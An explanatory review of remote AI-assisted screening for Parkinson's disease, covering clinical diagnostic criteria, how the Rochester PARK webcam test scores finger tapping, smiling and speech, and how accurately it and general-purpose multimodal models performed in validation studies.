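# Remote AI-assisted diagnosis of Parkinson's disease: reliability, clinical validation and the risks of replacing in-person assessment

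## What is Parkinson's disease, and how is it diagnosed today?

Parkinson's disease (PD) is a progressive brain disease that slows movement and usually causes tremor or stiffness. It kills nerve cells in the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain that supplies the chemical messenger dopamine to the circuits controlling movement. The English physician James Parkinson described the condition in 1817. *The Ecology of Care in Parkinson's Disease* (Vizcarra, 2026) puts the number of people with PD at 11.8 million in 2021, up from 2.5 million in 1990, and cites a projection of 25.2 million by 2050.

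Doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease by questioning and examining the patient, normally in a clinic. Software can now estimate from a short webcam or smartphone recording whether someone shows signs of the disease. The best-documented system is PARK, a web-based test from the University of Rochester that scores recordings of finger tapping, smiling and speech. How much of a clinic visit such a test could replace depends on what the doctor does during the visit.

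### Signs of the disease

The central sign of Parkinson's disease is bradykinesia, slow movement that becomes smaller or even slower with repetition. In *Definition and diagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, a summary of the German neurology society's guideline, Hopfner, Höglinger and colleagues (2024) note that this decline is typical of Parkinson's but may be absent in rarer diseases that resemble it. In the face, bradykinesia appears as hypomimia, a reduced range of expression. Speech may become quieter or less distinct.

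Rest tremor is a rhythmic shaking, four to six beats a second, in a completely relaxed limb. It subsides when the limb moves. A patient can have PD without it, although many people think of it as the mark of the disease. *The clinical diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Munhoz, Tumas and colleagues, 2024) compiled figures in which only about half of patients had tremor at rest, alone or mixed with tremor during action. Rigidity is a resistance that the examiner feels when bending the patient's relaxed limbs, so a camera cannot record it. Postural instability, a tendency to fall, comes late in PD, so doctors suspect another condition when it comes early.

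Other signs, including loss of smell, constipation, depression and REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which sleepers act out their dreams, can precede all of these by years. Munhoz and colleagues report that more than half of people with the sleep disorder and no other apparent illness develop a neurodegenerative disease after 12 years. Smell is a weaker clue. Hopfner and colleagues cite impaired smell in roughly 60–80% of people over 80, most of whom do not have PD, and in only 35% of one large group of early, untreated patients, though Munhoz and colleagues give 70–90%.

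An estimated 50–70% of the relevant nerve cells have already degenerated by the time movement problems bring someone to a doctor (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*). A test for movement signs, on video or in a clinic, will therefore usually find the disease years after it began.

### How a doctor reaches the diagnosis

No routine test can confirm Parkinson's disease (PD) in a living patient. Laboratories can detect the misfolded protein alpha-synuclein in spinal fluid with high accuracy, but collecting the fluid requires a needle in the lower back, and firm proof still requires examining brain tissue after death. In practice, doctors first determine whether a patient has parkinsonism, the group of movement signs typical of PD, and then look for its cause.

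The doctor first takes a history, asking when the symptoms started, whether they began on one side, how they have progressed and which drugs the patient takes. Antipsychotics and the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide can cause parkinsonism. Decline in sudden steps suggests that strokes are the cause. The doctor also asks about sleep and smell.

During the examination, the patient taps their fingers and feet, opens and closes their hands, and rotates their wrists while the doctor watches for movements that become slower or smaller. The doctor moves the patient's limbs to feel for rigidity, watches the resting hands for tremor, and checks walking and balance. The doctor also looks for restricted eye movements, poor coordination and abnormal reflexes, which can point to a different disease, such as progressive supranuclear palsy or multiple system atrophy.

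Doctors use formal criteria to make a diagnosis from these findings. The UK Brain Bank criteria, which go back to a 1988 paper by Gibb and Lees, have three steps. The doctor first establishes bradykinesia and at least one of rigidity, rest tremor or postural instability, then excludes signs of other causes, and finally looks for at least three supportive features, such as symptoms that began on one side or a strong response to medication. The 1999 Gelb criteria grade the diagnosis as possible, probable or definite, and a definite diagnosis requires an autopsy.

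The International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society (MDS) published the criteria now in general use in 2015. They require bradykinesia with rest tremor or rigidity, and no longer count postural instability. Some findings, such as a normal scan of the brain's dopamine system, rule out PD. Supportive findings can offset lesser warning signs, called "red flags". A patient with no exclusions, no red flags and at least two supportive findings has "clinically established" PD. The diagnosis is "clinically probable" if the patient has no exclusions, one or two red flags and at least as many supportive findings as red flags.

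Hopfner and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 434 people with PD and 192 with parkinsonism from other causes, in which the MDS criteria matched the experts' diagnosis in 92.6% of cases and the UK criteria in 86.4%. The study used expert opinion, not autopsy, as the reference standard. A later review of autopsy-confirmed cases, *Revisiting the 2015 MDS diagnostic criteria for Parkinson disease*, found that rest tremor and an excellent response to medication were the most useful supportive signs. It also found that some of the signs meant to count against a PD diagnosis were present in more than 5% of people with PD.

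The medication is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Most people with PD improve markedly on it, whereas people with the look-alike diseases tend to improve less or only for a time. An improvement of more than 30% on the standard motor score after a single dose counts as a supportive finding under the MDS criteria, although the German guideline advises against giving this test routinely.

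A first diagnosis is provisional, even when made in person, so the doctor continues to monitor the patient. In an Arizona study that followed patients to autopsy, PD was confirmed in 53% of those who had typical signs, responded well to levodopa and had been ill for less than five years, and in 88% of similar patients who had been ill for longer. Hopfner and colleagues therefore recommend re-examining patients over more than five years.

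This matters for any software because a study has to measure a test against a reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight studies with varying reference standards to develop and test PARK. Clinicians applied the UK Brain Bank criteria in one study, the Gelb criteria in another and the MDS criteria in a third. In Parktest, which recruited people worldwide through a public website, participants reported whether they had PD, and no clinician confirmed it.

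### Rating severity: the MDS-UPDRS and Hoehn and Yahr stages

After diagnosis, clinicians usually rate the severity of a patient's signs with the MDS-UPDRS, which Goetz, Fahn and colleagues (2008) described in *The MDS-sponsored Revision of the Unified Parkinson’s Disease Rating Scale*. Parts I and II of the four-part scale cover daily life, Part III is the motor examination, and Part IV covers complications of treatment.

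Part III takes about ten minutes. The rater gives 33 scores on 18 items, scoring many of them separately for left and right. Each score runs from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe), for a maximum total of 132. Five of the scores are for rigidity, according to *Relationship Between Each of the Four Major Motor Symptoms*. Four are for speech, facial expression and finger tapping, the abilities PARK records.

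For finger tapping, the patient taps the index finger on the thumb ten times, as fast and as wide as possible, one hand at a time. *An Expert System for Quantification of Bradykinesia Based on Wearable Inertial Sensors* reproduces the scoring rules. A score of 0 means the taps are fast, wide and regular, and do not shrink. A score of 1 means one or two interruptions, slight slowing, or taps that shrink only near the end. A score of 2 means three to five interruptions, mild slowing, or taps that shrink from midway. A score of 3 means more than five interruptions, a single freeze, moderate slowing, or taps that shrink right after the first. A score of 4 means the patient can barely do the task or cannot do it. Any one fault is enough for a given score, so a patient who taps quickly and without interruption scores 2 if the taps start to shrink at the fifth.

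The score measures severity but does not identify the cause, so someone with arthritic fingers can also score 2. The scale's designers also did not intend it for the earliest phase of PD, and *The motor prodromes of parkinson's disease* points out that subtle early changes can fall between 0 and 1.

The Hoehn and Yahr scale, published in 1967, is cruder and has five stages. In stage 1 the signs affect one side of the body, and in stage 2 they affect both. Balance begins to fail in stage 3, although the person can still live independently. Stage 4 brings severe disability, and a person in stage 5 needs a wheelchair or stays in bed unless someone helps. In *Utility of the new Movement Disorder Society clinical diagnostic criteria*, 93% of the 1,979 people with recent-onset disease were below stage 3, the group a screening test would have to detect.

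### Why there is demand for remote tests

Parkinson's specialists are scarce, especially outside cities. *Care access and utilization among medicare beneficiaries living with Parkinson's disease* (Pearson, Hartzman and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2019 records of 685,116 people with PD on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. Forty per cent saw no neurologist that year. Only 9.1% saw a movement disorder specialist, a neurologist with extra training in diseases like PD, and the share was lower among Black (5.4%) and Hispanic (4.6%) patients. The US had about 660 of these specialists, six of them in rural areas. Duke Today's *Filling a Gap in Parkinson's Care* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 neurologists a year complete the extra training. The shortage is far worse in low-income countries, which have up to 82 times fewer neurologists per 100,000 people than high-income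 ones, according to the World Federation of Neurology's *Global Status Report on Neurology* (2025).

*Wait Time to See a Neurologist After Referral Among Medicare Participants* (2025) found a median wait of 34 days, with 18% of patients waiting more than 90. People with PD waited 9.3 days longer than people with back pain. The American Academy of Neurology's *Study finds people wait an average of 50 days* (2026) reported that average for commercially insured Americans, who were much younger than the Medicare patients. Neither study found shorter waits where there were more neurologists, so the number of neurologists alone does not explain the delay. Both studies counted only people who eventually got an appointment. In England, about half of those referred in May 2025 saw a neurologist within the 18-week target, according to Parkinson's UK's *Ending the wait*.

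All the Medicare patients already had a diagnosis, so the 40% figure reflects poor access to care and is weak evidence of how often PD is missed. Parkinson's UK's *Thousands are living with Parkinson's undiagnosed and unsupported, our new research finds* provides better evidence. The charity estimates that up to 21,000 people in the UK have PD without knowing it, in addition to some 166,000 with a diagnosis, so up to about one case in nine is undiagnosed. Older European surveys that looked for PD in the general population found a higher share, with 24% of cases previously undiagnosed.

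Finding these people sooner helps only if someone can see them afterwards. Vizcarra warns that if detection grows faster than the services that support it, demand will probably rise without care improving.

### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

Screening means finding people who may have PD, diagnosis means deciding whether they have it, and monitoring means tracking it in people known to have it. A tool can be good at one and useless at another, and each use requires a different kind of study. Screening studies have to test people who do not yet know whether they have PD. Diagnostic studies also need patients with essential tremor, drug-induced parkinsonism and the other conditions that a neurologist has to distinguish from PD. Monitoring studies do not need healthy people, because they test whether the tool's score follows each patient's disease over time.

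Claims about remote tools often shift between screening, diagnosis and monitoring. On its web page *Parkinson's Analysis with Remote Tasks*, the Rochester group ROC HCI starts with the trouble patients have in reaching a doctor for diagnosis and monitoring. It then presents telemedicine as a route to screening and monitoring, and finishes with results on screening and on rating tremor. A quick reader could easily miss that diagnosis is no longer mentioned. Islam and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 paper, where they describe PARK as a way to identify people who could benefit from a neurological evaluation. Even so, the participants with PD in their two external validation studies already had a diagnosis, and the comparison group had no known movement disorder. These two groups are easier to tell apart than patients in a screening programme or a neurologist's waiting room would be.

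### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 100 invented patients take a remote test, and 20 of them have PD.

| | Has PD | Does not have PD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Test clears the person | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here 76%. A test that gave all 100 people a negative result would have a higher accuracy, 80%, but would miss all 20 people with the disease.

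People who receive a test result want to know how likely it is to be right. For a positive result, this is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 16 of 36, or 44%. For a negative result, it is the negative predictive value (NPV), here 60 of 64, or 94%. Both depend, sometimes heavily, on how common the disease is among the people tested. Hopfner and colleagues cite a general-population study of criteria for recognising PD before its full motor signs appear, in which specificity for predicting PD within three years was 98.8% but the PPV was only 40%.

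Most of these tools produce a score, and their developers choose a cut-off above which the test flags a person. A lower cut-off catches more patients but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the cut-off. If each of the 20 patients is paired with each of the 80 people without PD, the AUROC is the share of those 1,600 pairs in which the person with PD has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0.85 corresponds to 1,360 pairs ranked correctly. Two tests with the same AUROC can miss very different numbers of patients, depending on where their developers set the cut-off.

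## How does software turn a webcam recording into a risk score?

PARK turns three short webcam recordings into a number between 0 and 1, which users can read as the likelihood that they have PD. The software first tracks points on the hand and face and reduces their movement to a list of measurements. It converts speech into a separate list of numbers. These lists then go into three small neural networks, one for each task. A neural network is a formula with adjustable weights, which a computer tunes on examples with known answers, here recordings of people with and without PD. Each network makes a prediction, and another network, UFNet, combines the results.

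Much of this design is common in the field. *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (2026) cites a review by Amprimo and colleagues, who found that most video measurements of hand movement in PD rely on a few tracking programs. The reviewers saw standardisation and clinical validation as the main remaining obstacles.

### Recording the three tasks

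The user opens a website on a computer with a webcam and microphone. For each task, the site plays a video of someone performing it, and then the user records their own attempt. Langevin, Ali and colleagues (2019), in *The PARK Framework for Automated Analysis of Parkinson’s Disease Characteristics*, described the original version, which had seven tasks and took about 15 minutes. They designed it for older people with movement problems. Users can complete the tasks seated and without a helper, press the space bar instead of clicking, and repeat a recording that went wrong. The site uploads each recording to a server before moving on to the next task.

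The version that Islam and colleagues validated in 2026 scores three tasks. Users do the MDS-UPDRS finger-tapping test, tapping ten times with each hand. They smile and return to a neutral face three times. They also read aloud "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which contains every letter of the alphabet. The researchers left out walking because few people can fit their whole body in a webcam's view at home, and someone with PD might fall. They also left out a common speech test, holding a single vowel, because microphones and background noise affect it too much.

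The software discards unusable recordings, such as those where the hand is out of view or the length is far from normal. UFNet needs usable recordings of all three tasks to produce a score. Of the 1,865 participants with some usable data, 915 had all three. The other 950 had skipped a task or submitted a recording that failed an automatic check.

### Measuring finger taps

MediaPipe, a free tracking program from Google, locates 21 points on the hand in each video frame. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI to measure Parkinson’s disease severity at home*, developed the tapping measurements that PARK uses. Most of them depend on three points: the wrist, the tip of the thumb and the tip of the index finger. Lines from the wrist to the two fingertips form an angle that opens and closes with every tap. If **t** is the line from wrist to thumb and **i** the line from wrist to index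 finger, then

angle = arccos( **t** · **i** / (|**t**| |**i**|) )

The researchers used the angle because it stays the same when a person sits further from the camera, while the distance between the fingertips looks smaller.

The angle, plotted over time, forms a wave with one peak per tap. The height of a peak is the tap's amplitude, and the time between peaks is its period. Speed is the change in angle from one frame to the next, divided by the time between frames. The program drops the first and last taps, because people are often still moving their hand into or out of position. It summarises the rest with figures such as the median and the spread.

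Amplitude decrement, typical of bradykinesia, is the shrinking of a movement as it is repeated. Neurologists judge it by eye. The program measures it by comparing the final amplitude with the first and with the average, and by fitting a straight line through the peaks. If a person's first tap opens to 50° and each later tap opens 3° less than the one before, the line falls by 3° per tap.

Other features describe rhythm. The program measures how widely the wave's energy is spread across frequencies, because steady tapping concentrates it at one frequency and halting tapping spreads it over many. It also counts interruptions and freezes, during which the angle changes by less than 50° a second. An interruption lasts at least 10 milliseconds and a freeze more than 20. Both limits are shorter than a single frame, which lasts 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, so one slow frame meets both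 definitions.

The software calculates 65 features for each hand, 47 describing the tapping and 18 the movement of the wrist, for a total of 130. To find out which ones matter, the researchers compared them with neurologists' severity scores for 489 videos. The spread of speeds had the strongest correlation, at −0.56. A healthy person's finger accelerates away from the thumb and slows before touching it again, so its speed varies widely within each tap. This range narrows as the disease gets worse. Median amplitude also fell as severity increased, with a correlation of −0.50.

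All these figures depend on accurate tracking. If MediaPipe briefly loses the hand, the program estimates the missing positions. If several right hands are detected, the program uses the largest, on the assumption that the largest is closest to the camera. Tremor is a harder problem because shaking can blur the peaks that separate one tap from the next, distorting the period, frequency and amplitude. The 2023 study had no tremor ratings, so it could not determine how often this happens. In their 2026 paper, Islam and colleagues describe the tapping features as measures of rigidity as well as bradykinesia, but a video can show at most the indirect effects of rigidity.

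### Measuring smiles and speech

For the smile task, a second free program, OpenFace, estimates the strength of "action units", facial movements each produced by a fixed set of muscles. Adnan, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Parkinson's Disease with Smiles*, selected seven. The most informative is AU12, the lip-corner puller, which draws the corners of the mouth up and out in a smile. The others involve the cheeks, inner brows, dimples, parted lips, jaw and blinking. MediaPipe adds seven measurements, such as the width of the mouth and the opening of each eye, scaled by the distance between the irises. The software calculates the mean, variance and entropy (a measure of irregularity) of each of the 14 measurements over the clip, which gives 42 features.

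The choice follows the MDS-UPDRS, in which examiners assess blinking, loss of expression, spontaneous smiling and whether the lips part at rest. The match is imperfect because PARK's users smile on request, but a posed smile is still informative. In Adnan and colleagues' model, weaker lip-corner movement and a mouth that was more open on average both shifted predictions towards PD. Langevin and colleagues had already found less lip-corner movement in 127 people with PD than in 127 people of similar age without it.

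Adnan and colleagues also tested expressions of disgust and surprise. Adding them to the smile raised accuracy slightly on participants from the same sources as the training data. In a separate group from a US clinic, however, accuracy fell from about 80% with the smile alone to about 72% with all three expressions, which can happen when extra features make a model fit its training data too closely.

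For speech, the software uses features learned by a model instead of features chosen by hand. WavLM, a model trained on a large and varied collection of speech, converts the recording into 1,024 numbers, known as an embedding. The embedding reflects rhythm, articulation and voice quality, all of which PD can change, but the individual numbers have no clear meaning, so a doctor cannot check them as they could check a measurement of shrinking taps. The Rochester group accepted this because WavLM clearly outperformed traditional measures such as pitch and jitter (small irregularities in pitch) in the group's earlier work.

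### Turning measurements into a prediction

Islam, Adnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accessible, At-Home Detection of Parkinson's Disease via Multi-Task Video Analysis*, set out how the networks turn these features into a score. In its simplest form, a task network multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

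Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. During training, the computer adjusts the weights so that p moves towards 1 for people with PD and towards 0 for everyone else. Networks usually have extra layers between the features and the result. In the 2024 version, an automatic search for the best settings resulted in no extra layers for any of the three tasks, so each network was essentially a logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method.

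UFNet is deliberately simple. Cancer detection systems often learn from hundreds of thousands of samples, whereas UFNet had 799 complete sessions for training in the 2026 study. A large network could memorise so few people instead of learning what they have in common.

A single value of p does not show how stable the prediction is, so PARK uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate this. It runs the same recording through the network many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, so the answers vary slightly. Their average is the prediction for the task, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. The 2024 version used 1,000 runs each for tapping and the smile, and 10,000 for speech.

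UFNet then combines the tasks. It first converts the three sets of features into lists of equal length. Next it applies attention, a technique from language models that calculates how much weight each item in a set should receive:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d − ηΣ)

Q and K are two transformed versions of the task features, and QKᵀ measures how closely they match. Σ contains the three uncertainties, and d is a scaling factor. The constant η, set to 81.8 after the 2024 search, controls how heavily UFNet penalises uncertainty. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1.

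For example, a hypothetical user has an uncertainty of 0.01 for speech, 0.02 for the smile and 0.04 for tapping. If the features match equally well, the penalties are about 0.8, 1.6 and 3.3, so speech gets 65% of the weight, the smile 29% and tapping 6%. Without the penalty, each task would get a third. The weighted features then enter a final small network, together with the average prediction for each task, so a task with little weight can still influence the result. This network runs 30 times with dropout, and the average output is the risk score. A score above 0.5 counts as PD.

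Combining the tasks clearly helped. In the 2024 test, the AUROC was 0.93 with all three tasks and 0.88 with speech alone, the best single task. The evidence for the more elaborate parts of UFNet is weaker. UFNet classified 87.3% of the 197 test sessions correctly, about four more sessions than a simple majority vote among the three task networks (85.3%). The penalty for uncertain tasks raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.3% but left the AUROC unchanged. The paper's margins of error, about half a percentage point, come from training the model 30 times and testing it on the same people each time, so they do not show whether UFNet would keep its small lead with different people.

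### Reporting or withholding the result

Before showing a score, PARK calculates a 95% interval from the repeated runs and withholds the result if the interval includes 0.5. The published rule could refer to an interval for the average (mean ± 1.96 × SD/√30, where SD is the standard deviation) or for the individual runs (mean ± 1.96 × SD). The invented users below show the difference.

| | Average of 30 runs | SD | Interval for the average | Interval for single runs | Outcome |
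|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.72–0.84 | Reported |
| User B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.41–0.61 | Withheld |
| User C | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.47–0.67 | Depends on the calculation |

User A receives a score of 0.78, user B receives none, and user C receives one only under the narrower interval. In the 2024 test, UFNet withheld only 2.2% of results, which suggests that the researchers used the narrower interval. That would be a weakness, because the interval for an average shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 3,000 runs instead of 30, the software would withhold almost nothing, even though the extra runs would add no information about the patient.

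Withholding so few results raised accuracy only slightly, from 87.3% to 88.0%, which still means about one wrong answer in eight. The researchers then tried a stricter method, conformal prediction, which uses a separate group of people to set a standard for how typical an answer must be before the software accepts it. If both "PD" and "not PD" meet the standard, the software gives no result. Accuracy rose to 93.9%, or about one wrong answer in sixteen, but only 55.1% of sessions received an answer.

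PARK's predictions were more accurate when their estimated uncertainty was low. Islam and colleagues sorted the 2026 test sessions by the standard deviation of each session's predictions. Accuracy was 87.4% when the standard deviation was below 1.5 percentage points and 66.7% when it was above 4.5, although only 21 sessions fell into the second group. Even in the group with the lowest uncertainty, specificity was 77.1%, so PARK wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the people without PD. Dropout tests whether the network's score for a recording is stable. It cannot detect signs of PD that are missing from the recording, so someone with PD whose fingers, face and voice seem normal could receive a low score with little uncertainty.

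UFNet also does not account for recent PD medication, which can make the signs harder to see. Users see their likelihood of PD and an assessment of each task, and a chatbot can explain the result.

### What drives the score

Islam and colleagues estimated how far each input moves the score using SHAP, a method that replaces inputs with typical values from the training data in many combinations. Smile inputs accounted for 41.8% of the total effect on the score and speech for 37.0%, which leaves 21.2% for tapping.

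This order would surprise a neurologist, who relies heavily on slow limb movement and treats a reduced smile as one sign among several. The smile network is also less accurate on its own than the speech network. An analysis of PARK's errors seems to conflict with the order too. PARK was correct in all 28 sessions where only the smile was wrong, compared with 85.6% of the 56 sessions where only tapping was wrong. These results can be consistent with the order because SHAP measures how far an input moves the score, whether or not it moves it in the right direction. The 41.8% figure is therefore not the smile's share of PARK's accuracy.

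In the tapping task, the most influential features were shrinking amplitude, taps per second and regularity, which a neurologist would also assess. In the smile task, they were the movements of the lip corners, cheeks and inner brows. The speech features all come from WavLM's embedding, so no clinician can interpret the numbers that account for more than a third of the explanatory weight.

### Video features that a model learns by itself

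Researchers can also leave the choice of video features to a model, as PARK already does for speech. A video foundation model learns general patterns from a huge collection of videos, for example by predicting hidden parts of a clip, and then converts any new video into an embedding. *Benchmarking Video Foundation Models for Remote Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Islam, Hossain and colleagues, February 2026) compared seven such models on 32,847 webcam videos of 1,888 people (727 with PD) performing 16 tasks. The researchers left the foundation models unchanged, trained a small network on each model's output, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They did not use sound.

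The results for each task come from the model that did best on a separate validation set. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Sensitivity was 43% to 57%, so at the chosen cut-off even the most sensitive test missed 43% of people with PD. The table shows the three PARK tasks and the two tasks with the highest AUROC.

| Task | Best model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the palm up and down | V-JEPA2-SSv2 | 0.85 | 56% | 90% |
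| Opening and closing the fist | VideoPrism | 0.84 | 55% | 86% |
| Reading the pangram, without sound | VideoPrism | 0.81 | 50% | 87% |
| Smiling | VideoPrism | 0.80 | 51% | 84% |
| Finger tapping | TimeSformer | 0.76 | 43% | 86% |

Of the models tested, VideoPrism came first in 10 of the 16 tasks, mostly those involving the face and mouth. V-JEPA2-SSv2, which has extra training on videos of people handling objects, did best on most of the arm movements.

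Finger tapping had the lowest AUROC of all 16 tasks. The researchers suspect that general video models fail to capture small, fast movements. Handcrafted features did not do better in the 2024 study, where Islam and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 for tapping with those features and 0.77 with TimeSformer. Turning the palm may be a better test of movement. It was part of the original PARK but is not one of the three tasks PARK scores now.

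Handcrafted features still have an advantage for smiles, with an AUROC of 0.84 in the 2024 study compared with 0.76 for the best of four video models. VideoPrism narrowed the gap with 0.80 in the newer benchmark, but the two studies tested different groups of people. The benchmark also did not retrain the foundation models on PD videos, though doing so might improve them.

### Why a good AUROC can go with low sensitivity

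The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so a test can have a high AUROC and still miss many patients. Suppose five people with PD score 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and five people without it score 0.42, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If each person with PD is paired with each person without it, the person with PD has the higher score in 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a cut-off of 0.5 identifies only two of the five patients, a sensitivity of 40%. Lowering it to 0.33 identifies all five and produces one false alarm.

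Something similar probably happened in the benchmark. Most participants did not have PD, and a network trained on such a group tends to give low scores. Islam and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to suboptimal cut-offs and call for better calibration.

A different cut-off would detect more people with PD but also wrongly flag more people without it. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 77% each. Raising sensitivity to 90% would reduce specificity to about 58%. This approximation predicts the benchmark's sensitivity for the palm task to within about a percentage point. For screening, missing almost half of the people with PD matters more than the high specificity, which the abstract highlights as a strength for "ruling out healthy individuals".

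The Rochester group has given conflicting advice about where to set PARK's cut-off. The 2024 paper suggests a higher cut-off where healthcare resources are scarce, which would flag fewer people. The 2026 validation paper recommends favouring sensitivity in regions with poor access to care, which requires a lower cut-off. It also recommends limiting false alarms where health systems are overburdened, but many places have both problems.

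### Tests of general-purpose AI models

General-purpose multimodal models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, accept images, video or sound as well as text. In principle, a user could upload a tapping video and ask whether it shows signs of PD. Few researchers have published tests of this, and the results so far are mostly poor.

The closest evidence comes from videos of walking. *Explainable Parkinsons Disease Gait Recognition Using Multimodal RGB-D Fusion* (2025) compared a multimodal model that received raw video frames with the researchers' system, which extracts movement features first. The multimodal model classified 65% of cases correctly, and the researchers' system 82.5%. The comparison favours the researchers' system because it also received additional data about each case. Without these data, its accuracy was 70%. In one published example, GPT-4o labelled a frame as normal although the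 person was bending forward and had a reduced arm swing.

*Zero-Shot Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) tested four fairly small models on speech recordings in four languages, without training them on the task. The language model Llama 3 received a list of 71 acoustic measurements, while three audio models received the sound itself. Llama 3's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83% for Bengali speakers but 51–53% for English, Italian and Spanish speakers, little better than guessing. The audio models ranged from 30% to 69%. In Italian, Llama 3 identified only one of the 28 people with PD despite an AUROC of 0.81, an extreme case of the cut-off problem. *Assessing Large Language Models as Multimodal Reasoning Engines for Parkinson's Disease Detection* describes a test of GPT, Claude and Gemini on voice and handwriting measurements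 instead of video.

Studies of other neurological conditions suggest that the difficulty lies in detecting subtle movements and scoring impairment. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Pathologic Movements?*, tested multimodal models on 90 videos of seizures. Without special training, the models beat purpose-built networks on 13 of 18 features. They recognised postures and context well but struggled with the kind of subtle, rapid movements that matter in a tapping test. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), models could tell roughly what stroke patients were doing but could not reliably score their impairment.

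Eye movements show the same pattern. *Comprehensive Review of Nystagmus and Vertigo Diagnostics* cites a test in which Gemini 2.0 gave the right answer for 37.7% of 114 videos of eye-movement disorders. It recognised 81% of cases of third nerve palsy, which is easy to see, but only 20% of cases of ocular myasthenia, which is subtler. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do with a PD recording.

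Islam and colleagues give two main reasons for not using such models in PARK. The models need too much computing power to run on a user's own device, whereas UFNet has only 226,000 adjustable weights. Running them in the cloud would mean uploading recordings of patients' faces and voices, which raises privacy concerns. The February 2026 benchmark likewise used only models that the researchers could run on their own workstation.

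The computing argument is sound for a home laptop but weaker for a hospital, since one workstation with two graphics cards was enough for all seven video models. The privacy argument is limited because PARK's original design already sends recordings to a server, so a local model only avoids passing them on to another company. Neither argument concerns accuracy, and the 2024 study did not include a general-purpose multimodal model. It compared UFNet with other ways of combining the tasks, and compared its handcrafted features with four video models.

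## How accurate are these tests on people they were not built on?

A model can do well on the people whose recordings it was trained on and poorly on everyone else. To check for this, researchers set some participants aside before training, as held-out data. External validation is a harder test, which runs the finished model on people from a different cohort, site or dataset. In 2026, PARK classified about 80% of sessions correctly in one held-out group and two external groups. UFNet, the network inside PARK, had reached 88% on held-out data two years earlier, but the newer figure is better evidence of how the test would perform in use.

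### PARK's 2026 validation

Islam and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,947 people in eight studies and excluded 82 with corrupted videos, which left 1,865 participants, 670 of them with PD. They used six of the studies to train the model, choose its settings and test it internally. They reserved the other two for external validation and limited them to people who had never taken part in PARK research.

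| Study | Participants | Recording | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parktest | Volunteers from many countries | At home, alone | Training, internal test |
| SuperPD | People with and without PD near Rochester | Supervised, up to four times in two years | Training, internal test |
| ROOSTER-PD | Carriers of LRRK2 G2019S, a gene variant that can cause PD | Remote, yearly, with help if needed | Training, internal test |
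| Cluster-PD | Lawyers, some of whom had worked beside a site polluted with solvents | Supervised | Training, internal test |
| Parktest@InMotion | Clients of InMotion, a PD wellness centre in Ohio, and their caregivers | At the centre, with help if needed | Training, internal test |
| ROUTE-PD | People with and without PD at InMotion | Monthly for a year, mostly alone | Training, internal test |
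| Validation Study-1 | New InMotion clients and caregivers | At the centre, supervised | External test |
| Validation Study-2 | People with and without PD across the US | At home, alone | External test |

For the internal test, the researchers chose 100 people with PD and 100 without. A search program swapped people in and out to bring the group's mix of sexes, ages and ethnicities closer to set targets. PARK could score only 124 of the 200, because the other 76 had no session with usable recordings of all three tasks.

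The table below shows the results with their 95% margins of error, in percentage points. The numbers of sessions with PD were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Internal test | External, supervised | External, at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 124 | 87 | 66 |
| Sessions | 162 | 91 | 67 |
| Sessions with PD | 96 | 49 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80.2% ± 6.2 | 80.2% ± 7.9 | 80.6% ± 9.2 |
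| Sensitivity | 86.5% ± 6.8 | 85.7% ± 9.8 | 83.3% ± 13.7 |
| Specificity | 71.2% ± 10.9 | 73.8% ± 12.8 | 78.4% ± 12.7 |
| PPV | 81.4% ± 7.7 | 79.2% ± 10.8 | 75.8% ± 14.3 |
| NPV | 78.3% ± 10.6 | 81.6% ± 12.2 | 85.3% ± 12.2 |

The AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.87 in all three groups. These figures include every session, including those whose results PARK would normally withhold as uncertain.

The home test comes closest to the intended use. PARK flagged 25 of the 30 sessions from people with PD and cleared 29 of the 37 from people without it. With so few sessions, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Narrowing the margin of error to five points would take about 210 people with PD, seven times as many as the study had.

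The supervised test was only partly external, because its participants, though new to PARK, came from InMotion, which had also supplied two of the training studies. It therefore shows that PARK works on new people at that centre. The home test, which had participants from across the country, is better evidence that PARK works elsewhere.

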